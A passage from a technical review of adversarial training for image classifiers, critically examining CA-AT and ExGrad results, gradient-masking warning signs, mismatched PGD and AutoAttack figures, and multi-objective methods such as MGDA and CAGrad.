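In the main experiment, CA-AT beat weighted-average training by 27 points under PGD and by 4 points on clean images. The ResNet-18 that Xue and colleagues trained with CA-AT had 74.42% accuracy under PGD but 35.17% under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 record holder, a far larger network, has 73.71% under AutoAttack. Most of the reported gain in robustness seems to come from testing with weak attacks, though the gain in clean accuracy may be real.

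### The experiments

Xue and colleagues trained ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and WRN-28-10 networks for 200 epochs, using ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 to perturb the training images. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they tried weighted-average training at five values of λ (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and CA-AT at six values of γ (0.7, 0.75, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 1). Both λ = 0 and γ = 1 are ordinary training. When they plotted clean accuracy against robust accuracy, most of the CA-AT points with γ below 1 lay above and to the right of the weighted-average points, which suggests a better trade-off.

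Their most detailed comparison is between γ = 0.8 and λ = 0.5. The figures below are accuracies in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Weighted average | CA-AT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 82.39 | 86.59 | +4.20 |
| FGSM | 51.90 | 76.49 | +24.59 |
| PGD | 47.03 | 74.42 | +27.39 |
| MI-FGSM | 47.45 | 74.19 | +26.74 |
| APGD | 39.96 | 63.01 | +23.05 |
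| FAB | 80.90 | 81.77 | +0.87 |
| Targeted FAB | 65.38 | 68.61 | +3.23 |
| AutoAttack | not reported | 35.17 | |

MI-FGSM applies FGSM repeatedly, with momentum. The ResNet-34 results look even better, with 80.98% against 59.73% under PGD and 87.53% against 83.05% on clean images. CA-AT also performed better when Xue and colleagues replaced the adversarial loss with TRADES or with clean logit pairing, which penalises differences in a network's scores.

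The gains on CIFAR-100 were smaller, and Xue and colleagues show them only in plots, which cover several attacks, including AutoAttack. Xue and colleagues report that CA-AT still had the better trade-off.

In the remaining experiments, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned two vision transformers, Swin-T and ViT, that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. They trained only adapters, small modules inserted into every block. With Swin-T, CA-AT had better clean and robust accuracy on all four datasets. Its lead was larger on CUB-Bird (bird species) and Stanford Dogs (dog breeds), where the classes look alike, than on CIFAR. With ViT, the gain on Stanford Dogs was smaller. Each comparison used only three settings per method, one of which was ordinary training, leaving two points per method to compare.

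Xue and colleagues also report that CA-AT benefits from larger perturbations in training, while weighted-average training loses both clean and adversarial accuracy. It is unclear which experiment they ran, because the text describes a ResNet-34 trained at 8/255 and 16/255, but the caption of the same plot describes a ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 and 12/255.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

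Many early defences looked robust only because of gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference and found that seven relied on it. The paper's new attacks broke six completely and one partly. Some of the seven used operations with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and others ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. PGD-AT was one of the two defences that did not depend on masking.

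Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack, which sees only the network's outputs, succeeds more often than an attack that uses its gradients.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
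- A much larger budget does not make the attack much more successful.

None of these should happen if the attack works properly. For instance, every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so the larger budget can only help the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Carlini (2024), in *yet another broken defense*, used this kind of argument against a defence whose published accuracy on MNIST was over 60% at that budget.

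A badly configured attack on a normal network can also produce a warning sign. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting the loss at each step and trying smaller steps if the attack makes no steady progress. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) presents six automatic indicators that an attack's search has gone wrong and a procedure for applying the matching fixes.

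Passing the checks does not prove robustness either. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255, the noise raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 44.50%, below the network's accuracy without noise.

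### PGD and AutoAttack disagree

For most adversarially trained networks, accuracy is a few points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The drop was 4.3 points for the PGD-AT networks of Ye and colleagues. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a drop of 5.5 points, from 53.20% to 47.72%, for a ResNet-18 trained with a method labelled Cons-AT. For CA-AT, the drop is 39 points at γ = 0.8 and 45 points at γ = 0.9.

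The CA-AT network's adversarial accuracy falls by 11.4 points when APGD, which searches better with the same kind of loss, replaces PGD. The same change lowers the accuracy of Ye and colleagues' PGD-AT networks by 0.7 points.

The next table shows how the ranking of CA-AT networks depends on the attack. "DLR" marks networks that Xue and colleagues trained on perturbations found with the difference of logits ratio instead of cross-entropy. AutoAttack's targeted APGD also uses this loss.

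| CA-AT training | Clean | PGD | APGD | Targeted APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.8 | 86.59 | 74.42 | 63.01 | 40.04 | 35.17 |
| γ = 0.8, DLR | 86.46 | 67.20 | 64.29 | 41.47 | 32.60 |
| γ = 0.9 | 90.09 | 70.21 | 66.24 | 28.44 | 24.72 |
| γ = 0.9, DLR | 89.23 | 72.07 | 64.28 | 37.94 | 29.92 |

Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 increases accuracy under APGD by 3.2 points but reduces it under AutoAttack by 10.5 points, so choosing between these two values by APGD accuracy would select the less robust network.

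Xue and colleagues average each row's accuracy over 11 attacks. The four averages lie between 63.9% and 65.1%, and the researchers conclude that the choice of training attack matters little. But a real attacker can choose the most effective attack, so the lowest accuracy in each row is the most informative. Switching the training attack at γ = 0.9 raises that lowest accuracy by 5.2 points.

AutoAttack also lowers accuracy well below the level that targeted APGD reaches alone, by 4.9 points for CA-AT at γ = 0.8. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the full suite found no adversarial examples beyond those found by its two APGD attacks, which the paper treats as consistent with the absence of masking. The gap for CA-AT could be another sign of masking, or the stand-alone APGD run may have used fewer steps. The 2024 paper by Xue and colleagues specifies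 the training attack in detail but not the evaluation attacks.

### Larger budgets have little effect

Xue and colleagues attacked the same networks with perturbations of up to 32/255, four times the limit used in training. At that size, an attack can change each pixel value by up to about an eighth of its full range.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
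| CA-AT, PGD | 74.42 | 73.11 | 71.89 | 70.33 |
| Weighted average, PGD | 47.03 | 42.48 | 40.50 | 38.77 |
| CA-AT, MI-FGSM | 74.19 | 72.33 | 71.82 | 71.82 |
| Weighted average, MI-FGSM | 47.45 | 42.25 | 41.30 | 41.30 |
| CA-AT, APGD | 63.01 | 55.55 | 48.86 | 44.55 |
| Weighted average, APGD | 39.96 | 24.86 | 19.63 | 15.89 |

These results better support the conclusion that the attacks failed than the researchers' conclusion that CA-AT resists stronger attacks. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fell steadily to zero under seven-step PGD as the budget grew. CA-AT's accuracy under PGD falls by only 4 points.

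The MI-FGSM rows suggest part of the explanation. For both networks, the figures for 24/255 and 32/255 are identical to the last digit, which would happen if the attack never moved any pixel by more than 24/255. Training used ten steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 20/255. PGD with the same steps would have a similar limit, apart from its random starting point. If the evaluation also used these steps, the attacks at 24/255 and 32/255 were much weaker than attacks that could use the full stated limits.

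The attack's short reach can't explain the results at smaller budgets, though. Ten steps can cross the whole permitted range at 8/255 and most of it at 16/255, yet doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered CA-AT's accuracy by only 1.3 points. APGD scales its steps to the budget, and CA-AT still had 44.55% accuracy against it at 32/255. The weighted-average network's results are also odd, but less so.

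The comparison of one-step and iterative attacks is harder to interpret. Against the ResNet-18 trained with CA-AT, PGD is stronger than FGSM at 8/255, but by only 2 points. Against the ResNet-34 trained with CA-AT, FGSM is stronger by 1 to 2 points at 16/255 and above, possibly because of PGD's limited reach.

The most extreme case is probably a copying error. For the weighted-average ResNet-34, the paper gives accuracies under FGSM of 53.27%, 27.62%, 14.28% and 8.80% at the four budgets, far below the PGD figures of 59.73% to 54.43%. The same four FGSM numbers appear in another table as the results of a targeted L2 attack on the weighted-average ResNet-18. They fit the neighbouring figures there, so the FGSM column is more likely to be wrong. If it were correct, it would be a clear sign of gradient masking in the baseline. The conference paper by Xue and colleagues repeats the FGSM column.

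FAB adds little to the comparison because it is much weaker than APGD here. Targeted FAB leaves the weighted-average ResNet-18 with 65.38% accuracy, compared with 39.96% under APGD, although Croce and Hein found targeted FAB almost as strong as targeted APGD on the network of Mądry and colleagues. Xue and colleagues write that CA-AT does worse than the baseline only under FAB at larger budgets. In their table, it also does worse under targeted FAB at 24/255 and 32/255, by 1.8 and 4.6 points on ResNet-18.

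### A matched test with a stronger attack

The L2 results are the closest thing to a fair comparison, because Xue and colleagues ran a targeted version of APGD on both methods. Each cell gives ResNet-34 accuracy, first for CA-AT and then for weighted-average training.

| L2 budget | PGD | APGD | Targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84.11 / 78.00 | 75.34 / 52.55 | 53.01 / 53.25 |
| 1.0 | 84.12 / 77.91 | 72.49 / 38.06 | 25.71 / 26.83 |
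| 1.5 | 84.03 / 77.84 | 70.22 / 34.62 | 14.46 / 14.38 |
| 2.0 | 83.86 / 77.81 | 67.90 / 31.96 | 8.99 / 9.05 |

PGD is almost useless as an L2 attack on CA-AT. Quadrupling the budget lowers accuracy under PGD by only a quarter of a percentage point, while targeted APGD reduces the same network's accuracy to 9%. The step size may again be the reason. If the L2 attack kept steps of 2/255, ten steps would move the input by less than 0.08 in total, well short of even the smallest budget.

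Under untargeted APGD, CA-AT leads the baseline by 23 points at a budget of 0.5 and by 36 points at a budget of 2. Under targeted APGD, the two methods differ by at most about 1 point. The ResNet-18 results follow the same pattern, with differences of at most 1.5 points. The untargeted attack therefore fails much more often on CA-AT's networks than on the baseline's, which accounts for CA-AT's whole apparent advantage in L2 robustness.

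CA-AT's ResNet-34 still matches the baseline under the strongest L2 attack, with 4.5 points more clean accuracy. However, both methods trained on L-infinity perturbations, so they may not tie at the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. The comparison also includes only one value of λ, and the paper does not report how results vary between random seeds.

### The Square attack results

Xue and colleagues anticipated the objection that CA-AT masks its gradients. They replied that CA-AT also beats weighted-average training under Square Attack. This is the right kind of test, because masking can't hide adversarial examples from a search that ignores gradients. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they report:

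| Training | Clean | Square Attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.24 | 70.30 | 17.94 |
| Weighted average, λ = 0.5 | 76.27 | 68.08 | 8.19 |
| Weighted average, λ = 1 | 74.56 | 66.84 | 7.72 |
| CA-AT, γ = 0.8 | 81.17 | 73.44 | 7.73 |
| CA-AT, γ = 0.9 | 85.30 | 75.09 | 10.21 |

The first row undermines the reply, because a network with no adversarial training kept 70.30% accuracy, more than either weighted-average network. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, Square Attack left the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues with only 53.10%. An ordinary network is not more robust than that one, so Xue and colleagues must have used a much weaker attack, perhaps with a smaller budget or far fewer queries.

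Square Attack is so weak here that the results mostly reflect clean accuracy. CA-AT at γ = 0.8 leads the λ = 0.5 network by 5.4 points under the attack, but it also leads by 4.9 points on clean images. Both networks lose about 8 points under the attack. At γ = 0.9, CA-AT loses more than either weighted-average network.

The networks in this table also seem to differ from those in the main comparison. Clean accuracy at γ = 0.8 is 81.17% in this table and 86.59% in the main comparison, and at λ = 0.5 it is 76.27% and 82.39%. Xue and colleagues do not explain the difference. The Square Attack figures therefore can't confirm that the network with 74.42% accuracy under PGD is robust, even if the attack was stronger than it looks.

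### What a matched AutoAttack figure might be

The weighted-average network's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 is missing. It should be no higher than about 40%, since APGD alone reduces the network's accuracy to 39.96% and AutoAttack includes a version of APGD. In the PGD-AT networks of Ye and colleagues, accuracy was 3.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under APGD with cross-entropy. A similar drop would put the weighted-average network at about 36%, close to CA-AT's 35.17%. This estimate is rough because the baseline also shows some signs of masking or failed attacks, so its true accuracy could be several points lower.

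CA-AT can also be compared with published results from other methods. The Cons-AT network in *Robust Alignment* has 12.6 points more accuracy under AutoAttack than CA-AT at γ = 0.8, and 3.2 points less on clean images. Cons-AT may simply strike a different balance between the two goals, so TRADES is a closer comparison because it can be set to a balance similar to CA-AT's. With a TRADES coefficient of 1, the ResNet-18 of Zhang and colleagues had 87.01% accuracy on clean images and 44.68% under 20-step PGD. In reruns by Ye and colleagues, the TRADES network at β = 3 was 2.7 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD. Even a drop three times as large would leave Zhang's network slightly ahead of CA-AT on both clean and AutoAttack accuracy. Because the training recipes differ, this gives reason to doubt that CA-AT improves on existing methods but doesn't directly refute it.

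The main evidence in CA-AT's favor is the CIFAR-100 plots, which include AutoAttack results for both methods and show CA-AT ahead. Without exact numbers or repeated runs, it is hard to tell how large or reliable that lead is.

The main text of the November 2025 conference version repeats the table of L-infinity results on CIFAR-10 but omits the AutoAttack figures. It refers to an appendix with more black-box attacks, results on the larger TinyImageNet dataset, and a comparison with MART, another adversarial training method. It also links to a code repository. No independent replication seems to have appeared. Ye and colleagues cite CA-AT as related work, but their main comparisons use PGD-AT, TRADES and a method that perturbs the model's weights.

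### Batch normalisation as a possible cause

An unusual training choice could explain some of the strange results, although this is an inference that nobody appears to have tested. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales the values inside a network so that they have a standard mean and variance. During training, it does this using the mean and variance of the current batch. It also keeps running averages of both, which it normally uses at test time so that the prediction for an image doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

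Xue and colleagues write that they set the running mean and variance to "false" as a trick to boost robustness. This most likely means they switched off the running averages, so their networks use the statistics of each test batch. If so, the prediction for one image depends on the other images in its batch, and an attack that perturbs the whole batch changes the prediction for every image in it. A perturbation that causes a misclassification in one batch may fail to do so in another.

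Clean and perturbed images also produce different statistics inside a network. Waseda and colleagues identified mixing the two as one of two causes of lost accuracy in the kind of adversarial training they studied. A network that uses batch statistics avoids this problem when a test batch is entirely clean or entirely perturbed. It would lose that benefit if an attacker added one perturbed image to a batch of clean ones, which is a more realistic threat.

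The same setting could distort the AutoAttack figure. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once one of its attacks succeeds, so later batches contain a different mix of images. The network's prediction for an image could then change because of the other images in the batch, and this would count as a successful attack. The true robust accuracy of CA-AT's networks might therefore be higher than 35.17%.

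Batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because the weighted-average networks used the same setting and showed a much smaller gap between targeted and untargeted attacks. Overconfidence may also contribute. CA-AT gives more weight to the clean loss, which keeps falling as the scores for the correct class grow. Very large scores can cause masking under cross-entropy, but not under the loss used in targeted APGD, which would fit the sharp drop from APGD to targeted APGD. Dividing the scores by a constant before running PGD would be an easy test.

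Both explanations fit the adapter experiments less well. Swin-T and ViT normalise each image separately, so their predictions don't depend on the batch. Those results should be tested separately under AutoAttack.

### A fair retest

The cheapest useful step would be to run AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 networks that Xue and colleagues have already trained with weighted averages. A full retest would need more:

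1. Train both methods with normal running averages in batch normalisation, or test every image on its own.
2. Control for the greater length of CA-AT's updates.
3. Try a fine range of λ, γ and TRADES coefficients, with at least three random seeds each, and choose checkpoints on images outside the test set.
4. Run AutoAttack on the full CIFAR-10 test set at 8/255 and compare methods at equal clean accuracy.
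5. Increase the PGD budget, with step sizes to match, until accuracy reaches zero.
6. Run Square Attack with thousands of queries, and confirm that it defeats an ordinary network.

CA-AT would show an improvement if its curve of clean accuracy against AutoAttack accuracy were above the others by more than the variation between seeds. The current figures suggest it would do no better than choosing λ well, but they are too unreliable to rule out a small gain.

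Even that result would need one more check, because AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of some networks. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2025), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small convolutional network in front of a frozen classifier and trained the combination for about one epoch at a low learning rate. Nothing in the design obviously breaks the gradients, yet APGD and targeted FAB mostly failed. Square Attack still found some adversarial examples, so the researchers combined several such networks and chose among them at random, and Square Attack then failed too. With an adversarially trained classifier behind the front end, the ensemble had 90.8% accuracy under the full AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An attack designed for the ensemble reduced that to 18.2%.

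CA-AT's networks have no such front end and no deliberate randomness, but their outputs depend on the batch, which is unusual enough to warrant a dedicated attack. Such an attack could place each test image in a fixed batch of clean images, perturb only that image, and maximise its highest wrong-class score minus its correct-class score.

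## Choosing the update by its measured effect or by a constraint

CA-AT uses the angle between two gradients to set how much clean gradient to add, but the angle doesn't show how the resulting step will change the network's accuracy. ExGrad takes a small trial step along each available gradient and measures how the step changes the network's scores on attacked images. Constrained training sets an acceptable clean loss in advance and adjusts the weight of the clean gradient until the network reaches it.

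### Adversarial weight perturbation

ExGrad needs a third gradient, which comes from adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) introduced AWP in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* to reduce overfitting. They trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT for 200 epochs, and it ended with 84% robust accuracy on the training images but only 43% on the test images. Test robustness peaked at epoch 103. As training continued, the gap between training and test robustness widened, and moving the weights in a random direction raised the adversarial loss more and more steeply.

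AWP trains the network to keep a low adversarial loss even after a small harmful change $v$ to its weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le c\|\theta_l\|}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The bound applies to each layer $l$ separately, and $c$ is small, for example 0.01. The bound scales with the size of the layer's weights because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 can leave the network's output unchanged. In each training step, PGD perturbs the images, and then one gradient ascent step on the loss perturbs the weights. The program computes the gradient at the perturbed weights but applies it to the original ones.

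A flat loss is not enough for robustness. Wu and colleagues found that stopping PGD-AT early gave the flattest loss of the methods they compared but not the best test robustness, because the network had reached only 60% robust accuracy on the training images. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes AWP's gain mainly to reduced overfitting and reports that robustness falls if the weight perturbation is too large.

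### How ExGrad chooses its coefficients

ExGrad judges a gradient by its effect on the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin is positive when the network classifies the image correctly. Ye and colleagues process each batch as follows:

1. PGD perturbs the images, and AWP perturbs the weights.
2. The program computes the clean gradient $g_c$, the adversarial gradient $g_a$ and the AWP gradient $g_w$, which uses the perturbed images and the perturbed weights. It then restores the original weights.
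3. It takes a trial step along each gradient at a tenth of the learning rate, records the margin of every perturbed image, and undoes the step.
4. A small solver uses these measurements to choose three coefficients.
5. The optimiser takes one real step along $\beta_c g_c + \beta_a g_a + \beta_w g_w$.

Let $m_j$ be the current margin of perturbed image $j$, and $D_{ji}$ the change in that margin per unit of learning rate along gradient $i$. The solver maximises

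$$\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{m_j+\eta_p\sum_i\beta_i D_{ji}}{s_j}\right)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i\beta_i=1,\;\;\|\beta\|\le R$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $\eta_p$ is the trial learning rate, $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the image's scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The logarithm gives most influence to images with small or negative margins. The coefficients must sum to one, but they can be negative if the radius $R$ is large enough. The smallest possible $R$ is 0.577, which forces all three coefficients to be a third.

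This small problem is concave, so the solver can find the best solution, but that solution depends on two approximations. The prediction assumes that the effects of the three steps add up, and the trial margins come from perturbations computed before the step. A new attack on the updated network might find more damaging perturbations.

### Why the clean coefficient turns negative

At $R = 0.8$ on CIFAR-10, the solver returned a negative clean coefficient for 58.4% of batches in the first epoch, and the share soon approached 100%. The pattern was similar at $R = 1.0$ and $R = 1.2$.

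The solver can give the clean gradient a negative coefficient even when that gradient improves robustness, because the coefficients must sum to one and subtracting the clean gradient allows more weight on gradients that help more. Suppose a trial step along the clean gradient raises the average margin by 1 unit, and a step along either of two adversarial gradients raises it by 3. Equal coefficients would give a predicted gain of 2.33. Dropping the clean gradient and splitting the weight between the other two would give 3. Coefficients of −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 would give 3.67, the most that $R = 1$ allows. With a purely linear objective, the solver would return the same coefficients even if the clean step raised the margin by 2.9 units.

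The radius therefore largely determines how much of the clean gradient ExGrad subtracts. At $R = 1$, the lowest clean coefficient the constraints allow is −0.333, and the average at the selected checkpoints was −0.326. Because the average was so close to the limit, the coefficients must have barely varied between batches at those checkpoints.

An update that subtracts the clean gradient usually still lowers the clean loss, because both adversarial gradients tend to lower it. The table gives the net clean component of the updates, averaged over the last 50 epochs of training. This is the same measure as gradient entanglement, and it equals 1 for the clean gradient.

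| $R$ | Lowest clean coefficient allowed | Mean net clean component | Batches with a negative net component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.12 | 0.732 | 0.00% |
| 1.0 | −0.33 | 0.270 | 0.92% |
| 1.2 | −0.53 | 0.145 | 22.28% |

At $R = 0.8$, a small step along the ExGrad update lowers the clean loss about 73% as fast as a step along the clean gradient at the same learning rate. A substantial share of the updates raise the clean loss only at $R = 1.2$.

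To test whether the sign matters for accuracy, Ye and colleagues fixed the clean coefficient and let the solver choose the other two. All these runs used WRN-28-4 on CIFAR-10 with $R = 1$.

| Clean coefficient | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.91 | 55.53 |
| 0 | 83.27 | 56.44 |
| −0.1 | 81.81 | 57.12 |
| −0.2 | 81.17 | 57.40 |
| Chosen for each batch | 81.19 | 58.95 |

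Lowering the coefficient from 0.1 to −0.2 raised PGD-20 accuracy by 1.9 points and reduced clean accuracy by 3.7 points. The trade-off continues on both sides of zero. Fixing all three coefficients at their averages gave 58.35% PGD-20 accuracy, so choosing them for each batch added only 0.6 points.

The researchers also removed one gradient at a time. None of the three remaining pairs matched the full method, so the researchers concluded that subtraction requires both adversarial gradients. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because two coefficients that sum to one can't include a negative number if the radius $R$ is 1. For example, −0.1 and 1.1 have a combined length of 1.10, which exceeds that limit. For the clean and adversarial gradients, the best allowed choice was to give the clean one a coefficient of zero, which is PGD-AT. That pair's accuracy under PGD-20 was 53.37%, compared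 with 53.41% for PGD-AT. A fair test would allow a larger radius for the pairs.

These results suggest that adding clean gradient, as CA-AT does, reduces robustness, which contradicts the claim that CA-AT improves both clean and robust accuracy. But the evidence is limited, because ExGrad's solver uses only the margins of attacked images, so its use of subtraction doesn't show much about the best choice for someone who also values clean accuracy. The test of adding versus subtracting also used only PGD, on one network, with an AWP gradient that CA-AT doesn't have.

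In some methods, putting more weight on clean images can also improve robustness to attacks. *MMA Training* (2018) describes a method meant to increase the distance from each image to the decision boundary. Its original objective left the loss so flat around each image that it was hard for PGD to find useful perturbations during training. Adding a clean loss made the loss surface steeper, and most perturbed images then had a lower loss.

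### ExGrad under stronger attacks

The next table compares ExGrad with AWP on WRN-28-4 at a budget of 8/255. The figures are means over three seeds, with standard deviations.

| Dataset and method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AWP | 82.62 ± 0.34 | 56.48 ± 0.22 | 51.07 ± 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ExGrad, $R = 0.8$ | 83.75 ± 0.21 | 56.51 ± 0.17 | 51.25 ± 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, ExGrad, $R = 1.0$ | 81.19 ± 0.23 | 58.95 ± 0.09 | 50.71 ± 0.03 |
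| CIFAR-10, ExGrad, $R = 1.2$ | 79.77 ± 0.08 | 59.23 ± 0.27 | 49.96 ± 0.48 |
| CIFAR-100, AWP | 53.96 ± 0.21 | 31.28 ± 0.11 | 25.78 ± 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100, ExGrad, $R = 0.8$ | 57.80 ± 0.63 | 32.71 ± 0.16 | 27.53 ± 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100, ExGrad, $R = 1.0$ | 54.32 ± 0.24 | 32.99 ± 0.25 | 27.63 ± 0.27 |
| CIFAR-100, ExGrad, $R = 1.2$ | 50.70 ± 0.54 | 32.49 ± 0.14 | 26.77 ± 0.19 |

On CIFAR-10, ExGrad's AutoAttack gain at $R = 0.8$ is 0.18 points, less than the variation between seeds. The 1.1-point gain in clean accuracy is more convincing, but it may not come from subtraction. The run with a clean coefficient of zero in the previous table had almost the same clean and PGD-20 accuracy as ExGrad at $R = 0.8$.

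Larger radii improve accuracy only under some attacks. Going from AWP to ExGrad at $R = 1.2$ raises accuracy by 2.8 points under PGD-20 and 1.7 under APGD with cross-entropy, but lowers it by 1.1 under both targeted APGD and the full AutoAttack. This is probably because ExGrad measures margins on images that PGD has perturbed using cross-entropy, so it favours updates that defend against that kind of attack. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the response depends on the attack and suggest measuring it under several. The gains from subtraction at $R = 1$ should be read with the same caution, since the full method at that radius is slightly worse than AWP under AutoAttack.

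The evidence for ExGrad is much better on CIFAR-100. At $R = 0.8$, it beats AWP by 3.8 points on clean images and 1.8 under AutoAttack, both well beyond the variation between seeds. Results are mixed on ImageNet-100, a sample of 100 ImageNet classes tested at 4/255. ExGrad at $R = 0.8$ has 45.36% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.81% for PGD-AT and 43.21% for AWP, which is a weak baseline there. However, ExGrad's clean accuracy is 2.3 points below PGD-AT's.

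ExGrad's experiments control for step length, unlike CA-AT's. Rescaling each ExGrad update to the length of the AWP gradient changed PGD-20 accuracy by +0.07 points at $R = 0.8$, −0.30 at $R = 1.0$ and −0.37 at $R = 1.2$. Most of the gain under PGD therefore comes from the direction of the update.

ExGrad needs two more backward passes than AWP, plus the three trial steps. On one H100 graphics card, an epoch took 76.1 seconds with ExGrad, 52.5 with AWP and 44.2 with PGD-AT, so ExGrad took 1.45 times as long as AWP. Choosing checkpoints by their PGD accuracy on the test set may also favour ExGrad, because its largest CIFAR-10 gains are against PGD.

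### Pareto optimality and multiple-gradient descent

A network is Pareto optimal for the clean and adversarial losses if no other choice of network weights is at least as good on both and better on one. The pairs of losses that Pareto optimal networks reach form the Pareto front. Accuracies can be compared in the same way. On CIFAR-10, ExGrad at $R = 1.2$ is not Pareto optimal for clean and AutoAttack accuracy, because $R = 0.8$ has higher averages on both. If PGD-20 accuracy is used instead of AutoAttack accuracy, neither setting is better than the other on both measures.

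The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for a step that lowers every loss. As *MAdam* (2026) summarises it, MGDA chooses the weighted average of the gradients with the smallest length. For two losses, that means

$$\min_{0\le\alpha\le1}\big\|\alpha\,g_a+(1-\alpha)\,g_c\big\|^2,\qquad \alpha=\frac{g_c\cdot(g_c-g_a)}{\|g_c-g_a\|^2}$$

with $\alpha$ clipped to the range from 0 to 1. If the shortest average is not zero, a small enough step along it lowers both losses. If it is zero, no direction lowers both to a first approximation, and MGDA stops. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) calls such a point Pareto stationary. A Pareto stationary point need not be Pareto optimal, just as a point with zero gradient need not be a minimum.

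In the CA-AT example, the gradients are $g_c = (1, 0)$ and $g_a = (0.40, 1.96)$. MGDA gives the adversarial gradient a weight of only 0.14, and its update is (0.91, 0.28). Per unit of learning rate, this lowers each loss by 0.91, while the equally weighted average lowers the clean loss by 0.70 and the adversarial loss by 2.20. Compared with the average, MGDA loses most of the adversarial progress for a small gain on the clean loss because the clean gradient is shorter.

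This is a serious weakness for adversarial training because MGDA's update is never longer than the shorter of the two gradients, so its steps shrink as the network fits the clean images. If the clean gradient reaches zero, MGDA stops, however high the adversarial loss is. An ordinary network that fits its training images perfectly would already be Pareto stationary, since no step could lower its clean loss.

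*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* offers a compromise called CAGrad. It starts from the average gradient $g_0$ and looks nearby for the update $d$ that most improves whichever loss is improving least:

$$\max_d\;\min\big(g_c\cdot d,\;g_a\cdot d\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|$$

Setting $c = 0$ gives ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, and the direction approaches MGDA's as $c$ grows. When $c$ is below 1, CAGrad can stop only where the average gradient is zero, so it still optimizes the equally weighted loss.

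For the same two gradients and $c = 0.5$, the clean loss improves least, so CAGrad adds clean gradient to the average. The result is (1.30, 0.98), almost exactly half of CA-AT's update of (2.61, 1.96). This match is a coincidence of the numbers, but it shows that CAGrad can favour the clean loss as strongly as CA-AT does with a shorter step. CAGrad would protect the adversarial loss if that were improving more slowly, whereas CA-AT always turns towards the clean gradient.

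MGDA has mostly been tested on clean and adversarial losses for purposes other than training a classifier's weights, such as choosing its architecture. In *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024), MGDA uses both losses on validation images to adjust the parameters that select the network's structure, while the network's weights are trained on the adversarial loss alone. Using validation images probably also makes a vanishing clean gradient less of a problem. *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures* (2022) had earlier chosen MGDA for this kind of search because it should not make either loss worse. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) comes closer to ordinary training by balancing the clean loss against losses from pixel changes and from spatial changes to an image. None of these experiments compares MGDA with CA-AT.

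### What a fixed weighted sum can reach

CA-AT is motivated partly by the claim that weighted-average training fails to reach the Pareto front. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) explains that training with a fixed $\lambda$ can reach any point on the front if both losses are convex in the weights, as they are in logistic regression. Otherwise, part of the front may be non-convex, and *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) points out that weighted sums find only the convex part.

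Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example with a single parameter $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, where one loss is $\cos x$ and the other is $\sin x$. Every value of $x$ is Pareto optimal, because one loss rises whenever the other falls. At $x = \pi/4$, both losses are 0.71, so their equally weighted average is 0.71. At either end, one loss is 0 and the other is 1, so the average is 0.5. Changing the weight $\lambda$ can change which end minimizes the weighted average, but no value of $\lambda$ selects a point in between.

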